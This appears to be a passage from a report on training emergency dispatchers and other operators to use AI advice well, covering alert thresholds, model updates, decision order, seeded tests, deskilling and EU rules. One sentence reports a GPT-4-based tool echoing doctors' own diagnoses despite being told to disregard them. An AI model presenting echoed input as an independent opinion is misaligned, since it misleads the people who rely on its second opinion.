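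The Colorado examples suggest how to write a lesson without an answer key. Trainees read a case and its score, then list the facts the score already includes. This helps them avoid counting the same fact twice, as when a worker sees a high score, notices the family's long record and becomes even more worried, although the record produced the score. Trainees then name any fact the software lacks and explain whether it should make them more or less concerned. Before the lesson, several experienced workers should judge each case separately. Where they disagree, the trainer should show trainees the disagreement instead of picking one answer as correct.

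When outcomes become available, the service has to choose one that its own decision did not cause. Being taken into care is a poor measure, because it rarely happens to a child without an investigation. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records and started counting 30 days after a case entered the trial, because an investigation can lead to treatment for an old problem. An ambulance service could check which nurse-line callers went into hospital within the next few days and use those calls in later lessons.

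## Changing the model and the workflow with the training

Training can fix only the errors that operators would have avoided by using the advice better. Before planning a course, a service can estimate how many of these errors there are. It takes past cases with known outcomes and works out how well operators would have done if they had followed the best rule they could realistically apply, such as ignoring nurse-line advice on interpreted calls. If that rule would barely improve their decisions, the service needs a better model. If it would improve them a lot, the service should change the workflow where the advice arrives too late or operators have no time to check it, and train operators to avoid the remaining errors.

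Correcting people's tendency to give AI advice too little weight can be worthwhile with one tool and not with another. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed the answers of 643 people to multiple-choice questions, which they answered with help from one of two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting this raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with the weaker Llama model. A trainer who looked only at how often people ignored the advice would have given both groups the same training.

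### When most alerts are false

If more than four in five alerts are false, as in Copenhagen, the service can raise the threshold for showing an alert. Teaching dispatchers to obey the alerts is the wrong remedy in that case.

A vendor's accuracy figure may not show how many of a tool's alerts are false. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested software that looks for signs of disease in X-rays of dogs. The software was right 94% of the time, but only 52% of the findings it flagged were real, because 93% of the possible findings were absent.

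The table shows what a higher threshold might do in an invented service with 100,000 calls, 600 of them cardiac arrests.

| Threshold | Arrests with an alert | Arrests without an alert | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 510 | 90 | 2,490 | 17% |
| Middle | 420 | 180 | 630 | 40% |
| High | 300 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one removes about 21 false alerts for every true alert lost, while moving from the middle to the high one removes only about four. Only a better model could reduce false alerts and missed arrests at the same time.

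Whether a higher threshold helps patients depends on how dispatchers respond to alerts for arrests they would otherwise miss. Suppose the model flags 60 such arrests at the low threshold, 45 at the middle one and 25 at the high one. Dispatchers who act on a quarter of the alerts at the low threshold catch 15 arrests. To catch as many, they would have to act on a third of the alerts at the middle threshold, or 60% at the high one. If more precise alerts don't make dispatchers that much more responsive, raising the threshold saves ambulance journeys but means that dispatchers catch fewer of these arrests.

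The service could also use two thresholds, a low one that prompts the dispatcher to ask again about breathing and a high one that recommends the full response. Either way, the training has to change with the settings. In the example, raising a single threshold from low to middle doubles the number of cardiac arrests without an alert, so dispatchers need more practice on calls where the software misses an arrest.

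### Why the most accurate model may not make the best team

A less accurate tool can lead to better decisions if the service teaches dispatchers where it fails. Suppose a service has to choose between two tools, and 20 of every 100 calls go through an interpreter. Tool A is right on 92 calls and its errors follow no pattern, so dispatchers who follow all of its advice are also right on 92. Tool B is right on 88, and all 12 of its errors are on interpreted calls. With B, dispatchers can follow the advice on the other 80 calls and decide the interpreted ones alone. If they are right on 16 of those 20, they get 96 right in total.

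A model can also add little because it relies on evidence the operator already has. Suppose a cardiac arrest and a faint are equally likely before a dispatcher hears two clues. The patient's colour favours an arrest by 5 to 1, and the caller's remark that the patient is breathing favours a faint by 3 to 1. Together, the clues favour an arrest by 5 to 3. The software uses only the remark about breathing and reports a probable faint. A dispatcher who treats this report as new evidence counts the remark twice, and now favours a faint by 9 to 5.

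Kong and colleagues show mathematically that, for people who double-count in this way, a more capable AI can make decisions worse. The risk arises when

$$\text{overlap} > 1 - \frac{\text{weight}}{2}$$

*Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and *weight* is how much the person counts the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning no discount. Someone who gives the AI's evidence full weight is at risk once the overlap exceeds 50%. Kong and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.285, at which the overlap would have to exceed about 86%. Some distrust can therefore protect people from counting the same evidence twice. A course that removes the distrust without teaching people what the tool bases its advice on could do harm.

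### Updates that catch operators out

People learn from experience where they can trust a system, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a tool especially helpful with older patients. An update raises the tool's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors on older patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting it.

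*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

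Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, for example if Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. If the update also introduced new errors, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when Marvin failed. The game was simpler than real work, since players had no expertise of their own, but dispatchers also learn from experience which advice to check.

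Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what worked before with a *compatibility score*:

$$\text{Compatibility score} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 860, but the new one is wrong on 60 cases that the old one got right. The new version is still right on 740 of those 800 cases, so its score is 92.5%. It is also right on 120 of the 200 cases that the old version got wrong.

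This update can still make the team worse. Suppose operators accept all the right advice and have learned to catch a share $q$ of the old version's errors, but at first catch none of the 60 new ones. They make $200(1-q)$ mistakes before the update and $80(1-q)+60$ after it. The update adds mistakes whenever $q$ is above one half, and it adds more as $q$ rises. Operators who caught 70% of the old errors would go from 60 mistakes to 84, while operators who caught none would go from 200 to 140.

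Trainers should show operators those 60 cases before the update goes live. If many have something in common, such as a bad phone line, trainers can teach that as a rule, as with any other weak region. If they have nothing in common, operators can't learn to recognise them, and the service should ask the developer to reduce the new errors. Operators should also see some of the 120 corrected cases, or they may keep overruling advice that is now right. No study here has tested such a briefing, but it would take little time compared with weeks of learning from mistakes.

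Every case counts equally toward the score, so a score of 92.5% could hide 60 missed cardiac arrests. For this reason, someone has to read the cases in addition to counting them.

Developers can also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The predictions improved every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, and the first gains reduced accuracy only slightly. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored the penalty to each user, which would be hard in a control room where everyone shares one tool.

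A tool based on a language model can give different answers to the same case even when its version hasn't changed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports that this happened when doctors entered identical cases into a customised version of GPT-4. A service should therefore run each test case several times on both the old and new versions, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

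### Advice before or after the operator's own judgment

A workflow can show operators the advice along with the case, or only after they have recorded their own judgment. Recording their judgment first gives them something to compare with the advice, which should make them less likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking.

*To Trust or to Think* provides some evidence that it does. In this 2021 experiment, 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to request it. When the advice was wrong, people in these slower designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. But they did no better across all the meals, and they found the system more complex. People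 tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The three slower designs did not differ detectably, so making people wait may work as well as making them record an answer first.

Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's advice immediately, and the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the findings with the most reliable correct answers.

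| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Made a diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice followed less of it, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and rated the advice as less useful. If these rough figures held elsewhere, deciding first would improve accuracy only where the AI was wrong in more than a third of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly concludes from an experiment on predicting re-arrest that deciding first could improve reliance, but did not necessarily help people recognise when the AI's prediction was better than their own.

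The extra time varies by study. Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable delay, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they diagnosed first (723 seconds against 631).

#### The case for showing advice immediately

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which doctors did better when they received advice while making a judgment than when they received it afterward. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from the later advice.

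Individual experiments disagree on whether doctors should see AI advice before or after making their own diagnosis. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate, and better at telling right advice from wrong, when the advice came after their own diagnosis. In Everett's trial of 70 doctors, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The 3-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

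Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, even though showing the advice from the start gives better results overall. An early judgment makes people hold on to their own answer, so they resist good advice as well as bad. If the AI in most of the 52 studies was right more often than the doctors, this resistance would have hurt the doctors' results more than it helped.

It would also explain why senior clinicians gained so little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which reports on an AI for diagnosing eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary diagnoses when the AI's main suggestion differed, and experts changed 42.6%. Overall, 70.4% of the changes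 corrected an error and 6.3% replaced a right diagnosis, so keeping the first diagnosis often meant missing a correction. *The Devil's Advocate* adds that late advice makes a contradiction more obvious, which senior experts may feel as a threat to their standing.

Some of the difference may come from better models or easier cases in the studies with simultaneous advice, rather than from the order. Comparing across studies cannot rule this out. Deciding first also does not always make people resist advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the five doctors who diagnosed first agreed with the AI in the end more than the six who used it throughout, but these groups are too small to be strong evidence.

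A service should therefore choose, for each task, whether operators see the advice before or after they decide. Cardiac arrest alerts should appear immediately, because delay can be fatal. For less urgent decisions, it makes sense for operators to decide first if the advice is often wrong or if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. A service could also show advice only when it differs from the operator's choice. This interrupts operators less often, but a larger share of the alerts they see will be false.

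If operators do go first, the software must not have access to their answer before it produces its own. Otherwise it may repeat their answer, and they could mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had entered them first, compared with 3% of cases where the doctor had not. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's diagnoses.

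### Studying call handlers before designing a tool

Another way to avoid a workflow problem is to study how experts make decisions before choosing any software. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, did this with four experienced emergency call handlers at West Midlands Police. They asked each handler to describe a memorable call from start to finish, including the decisions, doubts and knowledge involved at each point. They then mapped the work and checked the map with the handlers.

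The map shows which effort improves a decision and which only burdens the handler. The handlers said that most emergencies were clear within the first minute, although recognising them had seemed an obvious job for AI. When the location data were poor, however, the handlers had to search several systems by hand while trying to support the caller. The searches followed well-defined steps and needed little judgment, so Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon recommend automating them and letting the handler review the result.

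Choosing a category for the call involved both kinds of effort. One handler said that "half the people in the room won't remember" the category for unlawful encampments, and software could easily list the options. But deciding whether a reported assault is also domestic abuse takes judgment and affects which questions the handler asks next.

The handlers' confidence about emergencies needs checking against records, because people asked to recall a memorable call are unlikely to describe an emergency they never recognised. Copenhagen's medical dispatchers, for example, missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests. The four handlers were also all experienced and from one force, so their accounts can't show what newcomers find hard. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon accept that less experienced staff might benefit more from technology, and see a possible role for it in less obvious emergencies.

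Still, the study suggests that freeing handlers from searching for addresses, which a training course could not do, may give them time to question doubtful recommendations.

### Should a strong model decide some cases alone?

If a model is much better than its operators, letting them overrule it may do more harm than good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. More elaborate displays did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Moghaddam and Alipour also cite an analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, especially when making decisions.

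Kong and colleagues turn this into a policy. A service should withhold a weak model's advice, show a stronger model's advice, and let the model decide once it outperforms the person using it. They estimate that GPT-4o had already reached the last stage on the multiple-choice questions. Models have improved greatly since, so they will probably reach that stage on more tasks.

The best reply is that these averages are correct but don't show which cases to hand over, since a model can't pick out the calls that depend on something only the operator can hear. Counting overrides also gives every error the same weight. The overrides in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would have been worthwhile if catching a wrongly refused ambulance outweighs about two unnecessary overrides. Training might also improve the ratio of useful to unnecessary overrides.

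Users who took part in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) thought full automation was highly unlikely because their work is so complex and changeable. This prediction about their own jobs is not evidence that they make better decisions than a model.

The reply is convincing when software would refuse help, but much less so when it would send help. A dispatcher can recall an unnecessary ambulance, but nobody may notice that a caller needed one and didn't get it. A service could therefore let software send the full response automatically above a high threshold, let the dispatcher cancel it, and leave every refusal to a person. At the high threshold in the invented table, the software would send the full response to 400 of 100,000 calls, and 300 of those would be real cardiac arrests.

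According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Kent Police has a tool that scores how likely officers are to solve a crime, which helps them decide whether to continue an investigation. The force does not use it for domestic abuse, hate incidents or crimes against vulnerable people.

The Kent tool also illustrates a danger of automating refusals. It was trained on past investigations, so a type of crime that officers once neglected may look unsolvable. If software closed such cases by itself, nobody would investigate them and find out that the score was wrong. A service that automates any decision should therefore send a random share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, to operators who decide without seeing the software's answer, and should follow up the outcomes.

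## Testing and renewing operators' skill after deployment

The experiments that compared trained and untrained people tested them within days of the lesson. Dispatchers may use a tool for years, so a service has to find out for itself whether they still catch wrong advice long after the course. Ordinary work gives little sign of this, because if the software is right 95% of the time, a dispatcher who has stopped checking it still makes the right decision on nearly every call. The service may never learn what happened on the other calls.

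The service already knows the answers to seeded cases, so it can use new ones to test operators soon after the course and again some months later, to see whether their scores hold. Randomly staggering the refresher courses makes the comparison fairer. For example, a randomly chosen half of the operators could repeat the training after six months, and everyone could take the same test three months later. If both halves do equally well on enough cases, the service can leave a longer gap before the next refresher.

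### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports already test their X-ray screeners like this during normal work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the method, called *threat image projection*, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. For 1% to 4% of bags, the computer adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also see a message when they miss a fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

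The idea is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Besides measuring performance, the fictional threats keep screeners used to finding threats. This matters because people overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and the errors of a very accurate AI tool are also rare targets.

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores help identify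 the better screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find, because screeners caught a larger share of the fictional ones. In an earlier study, screeners at an international airport thought that about a third of fictional threat images looked unrealistic.

Scoring one person reliably takes a lot of data. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Over the whole period, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 fictional threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 took an average of 481.

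The test also became less informative over time. Reaching 0.7 took 93 fictional threats in the first six months and 189 in the last six, because by then most screeners scored so high that their results barely differed. They may have improved, or may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A dispatch service that reuses its practice calls can expect the same problem.

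The airport system would need two changes to test reliance on AI. The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosives detection, so the screeners had no advice to accept or reject. A dispatch service would have to plant the advice as well as the case, for instance by playing a recorded cardiac arrest call and showing no alert. The airport data also had no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. A test for dispatchers therefore also needs cases in which the AI's advice is correct.

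Even airports that use fictional threats still need covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the computer reports that it didn't add one.

### Planted errors in police reports

Software that drafts reports for American police officers can insert deliberate errors for them to remove. Draft One, made by the Taser and body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person account. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting named "Intentionally insert obvious errors for removal", which is meant to ensure that officers read drafts carefully. The errors appear only after the officer accepts the draft into the report, and the officer must remove them before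 copying or submitting the text. Departments can also require a minimum amount of editing.

*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley's 2024 critique for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. It also quotes Axon's chief executive, who conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the feature. Voice Media Group's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use the feature, while Arvada and Westminster have turned it off.

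Draft One's real mistakes are harder to spot than a deliberately inserted error such as a squirrel. When Arvada police demonstrated the software on a staged car theft, it changed the victim's surname from Martines to Martinez and a vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept police narratives written with AI, partly because they expect officers to miss some of the smaller errors.

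In 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that a bug had let officers get past the safeguards at least three times. It also objected that nobody could check how much officers corrected, because the software didn't keep its original drafts. That objection is now weaker, since Axon's 2026 guide tells administrators how to view original drafts. A department that keeps them could compare a sample with the recordings and signed reports, and count how many of the software's own errors officers had missed.

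That count would be more useful than the planted errors, which show only that an officer reads closely enough to notice nonsense. Every officer eventually passes, because the software blocks the report until the nonsense is gone. More realistic errors would be dangerous in a real report, because a planted change to a street name or a suspect's words could reach a court if the block failed. Departments can safely plant realistic errors in practice reports about staged incidents.

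### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a service wants to show that training raised the share of wrong advice that operators reject from 60% to 80%. It compares a trained group with an untrained one, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

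where $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.8 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.7. The result is 82 after rounding up.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but one operator's decisions tend to be alike. If each operator judges $m$ cases and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is $\rho$, the service has to multiply the number of cases from the formula by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With four cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so the service needs about 107 cases per group, or 27 operators. Giving each operator ten cases would reduce the number of operators per group to 16, but they would have to judge 156 cases in total.

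The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The airport figures imply a correlation of about 0.02, which would reduce the number of operators from 27 to 22. But screeners have to meet a common standard and may be more alike than dispatchers, so 0.1 is a safer figure for planning. These totals count only the cases with wrong advice. If two-thirds of the seeded cases contain right advice, each of the 27 operators would judge 12 cases in all.

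Detecting a decline in operators' skill takes a lot of data. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes 294 independent cases per test, or 383 if each operator judges four cases, which requires 96 operators. Few control rooms have 96 dispatchers, so most would have to combine several rounds of testing or pool results with other services. A small test that finds no significant fall doesn't show that the training has lasted.

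Four cases are also too few to identify a weak operator. Even with a correlation of 0.1, an operator's score would have a reliability of only 0.31, and at the airport's correlation the reliability would be 0.07. The service can use the results to judge the course and give operators private feedback, but it should not discipline anyone over them.

### Seeding live emergency work

No service should plant wrong advice on a real emergency call. A dispatcher who accepts it may leave a patient without an ambulance, and a caller can't wait for a second check the way a bag at a security checkpoint can. The Copenhagen trial hid alerts from dispatchers at random, but only while nobody knew whether the alerts helped.

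Some seeding is still possible during a shift. In a quiet period, the software could offer a dispatcher a recorded call with planted advice and withdraw it as soon as a real call comes in. A list of non-urgent incidents could include an invented one, provided that the software reveals it once the dispatcher has chosen and before anyone sets off. The following safeguards would be sensible, though no one has tested them together in a control room:

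- The software ends the exercise before it can send a crew, an officer or a message.
- It adds no seeded cases while callers are waiting, and a supervisor can stop an exercise at any time.
- Operators know that seeded cases exist and how managers will use the results, but not when the cases will appear.
- The service labels every seeded case in its records, so that none ends up in a patient's file, the crime figures or the data that developers use to update the model.

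Simulation is the only safe setting for an exercise if a mistake could harm someone before the software can intervene, or if the exercise would tie up an emergency line or a crew. These cases include cardiac arrest alerts, armed police responses and military targeting. Fake calls on live emergency lines may also make dispatchers slower to believe a real caller who sounds odd, because they suspect a test.

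Aviation researchers have long used simulators to test pilots with bad advice that would be too dangerous to give them in flight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

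People in a simulator know that someone is watching, so they may perform better there than at the end of a night shift. To check this, a service can look each month at the tool's real recommendations that later proved wrong and count how many of them operators rejected at the time.

### Losing the ability to work without the tool

Even operators who use advice well may become worse at deciding without it. They still need that skill for when the software fails, as it did on a quarter of Copenhagen's calls, and for noticing when the advice is wrong.

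The most direct recent evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

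A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
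| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a lasting fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors also gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

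Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss of skill may be temporary. If that is right, dispatchers could still be affected, because they alternate between calls with advice and calls without it, much as the Polish doctors did.

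No comparable study has followed dispatchers or police officers. Regular practice without the system is worthwhile even if no one has proved that they lose skill, because it costs little and lets the service measure their unaided accuracy. The service needs that measurement anyway, because a rule such as "set aside nurse-line advice on interpreted calls" starts to do harm if dispatchers' unaided accuracy falls far enough.

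Every few months, a service could test each operator on a short set of recorded calls without the software's advice, then give feedback. The set could include some of the types of call that the software handles badly. No study shows how often operators need this, so the service would have to start with a guess and adjust the interval based on their scores. Switching off useful advice on live calls to keep operators in practice is much harder to justify, because the resulting mistakes could harm patients.

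### When to retrain

A yearly refresher may come months too late if something changes at work. A service should retest its operators after any of three kinds of change and retrain them if necessary.

- **A model update.** Operators should practise on any new errors before it goes live.
- **A change in cases.** A new illness, a new type of fraud or a revised protocol can make old lessons wrong even if the software stays the same. Criminal investigators interviewed for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* said that tools have to keep up with changes in offenders' behaviour and official guidance, and that experts should monitor them regularly.
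- **A drift in override rates.** Operators who overrule the advice less and less may have stopped checking it, while a rising rate may mean that they have lost faith in it.

Override rates vary by chance, so a service needs a rule for when to react. If operators normally overrule 20% of the advice and see 500 recommendations a month, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

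A common rule is to investigate any figure more than three standard errors from normal, which here means below about 15% or above about 25%. A slow drift can stay within those limits for months, so the service should also look at the trend over the year.

An unusual override rate is a reason to run a seeded test before booking a course. If the tool has become less accurate, operators ought to overrule it more often, and teaching them to follow it again would do harm. The seeded cases show whether the recommendations they reject are wrong.

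### What the rules require as of December 2026

In the European Union, emergency services that use AI must already support their staff's AI literacy. Stricter duties to train the people who oversee high-risk systems will apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

The literacy duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that deploy them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's experience and the setting in which they use the system, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty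 didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small companies.

Articles 14 and 26 relate more directly to training. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works.

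The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and medical help. It also includes some police tools, such as certain systems that assess the risk of reoffending. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A type and model of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date has a grace period, which ends if its design changes significantly. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

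British police forces follow a National Police Chiefs' Council covenant that commits them to using AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust.

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is not legally binding, but it calls on states to train the personnel who use or approve military AI. They should learn what the AI can and can't do, so that they can judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

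That provision covers only one of the two ways to misuse advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Training soldiers only to resist automation bias would not prepare them any better for such a case.

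Neither the AI Act nor the declaration sets a minimum score for catching wrong advice. EU rules on baggage screening are stricter and require extra training for screeners whose scores on fictional threats fall below a threshold.

### Blame and the authority to overrule

Training can't change decisions if operators expect trouble for acting on what they have learned. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a probability $p$ that the advice is wrong. Wrongly overruling it would bring an amount of blame $B_o$, and wrongly following it would bring $B_f$. To keep the expected blame as low as possible, the dispatcher should overrule the advice only if

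$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}$$

If managers blame dispatchers equally for following bad advice and for overriding good advice, dispatchers have reason to override once the advice is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If managers treat a mistaken override four times as harshly, that threshold rises to 80%. A course might then teach dispatchers to recognise calls on which the advice is 70% likely to be wrong, and they would still follow it every time. Conversely, an operator who expects to carry all the blame for following a bad recommendation has good reason to reject sound ones.

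Managers may create this imbalance without meaning to. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. Overruling a machine looks like an action, while following its advice may look like doing nothing. Reviewing only overrides has the same effect, because it misses cases in which someone followed wrong advice.

The right response to a mistake also depends on how the operator made it. Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with following a machine without looking at contrary evidence that was easy to find. They call it *deference* when the operator has seen such evidence and follows the machine anyway. Their example is American Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who acted on the system's threat classifications although they had noticed that it was unreliable. Three aircrew in friendly aircraft died. More practice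 in checking might help an operator who didn't look, while one who looked and still deferred may need clearer permission to disagree.

Neither description is fair to an operator who had no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. A service should therefore look at how many calls a dispatcher was handling and how many seconds they had to decide before sending them on another course.

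Operators need the authority to reject AI advice in practice as well as on paper. A dispatcher who needs a supervisor's approval to reject a nurse-line recommendation will probably accept some that seem wrong, especially when the supervisor is busy. For urgent decisions, operators should be able to send help first and explain later. Reviewers can then draw a random sample of decisions that includes both followed and rejected advice, and judge each one on what the operator could have known during the call.
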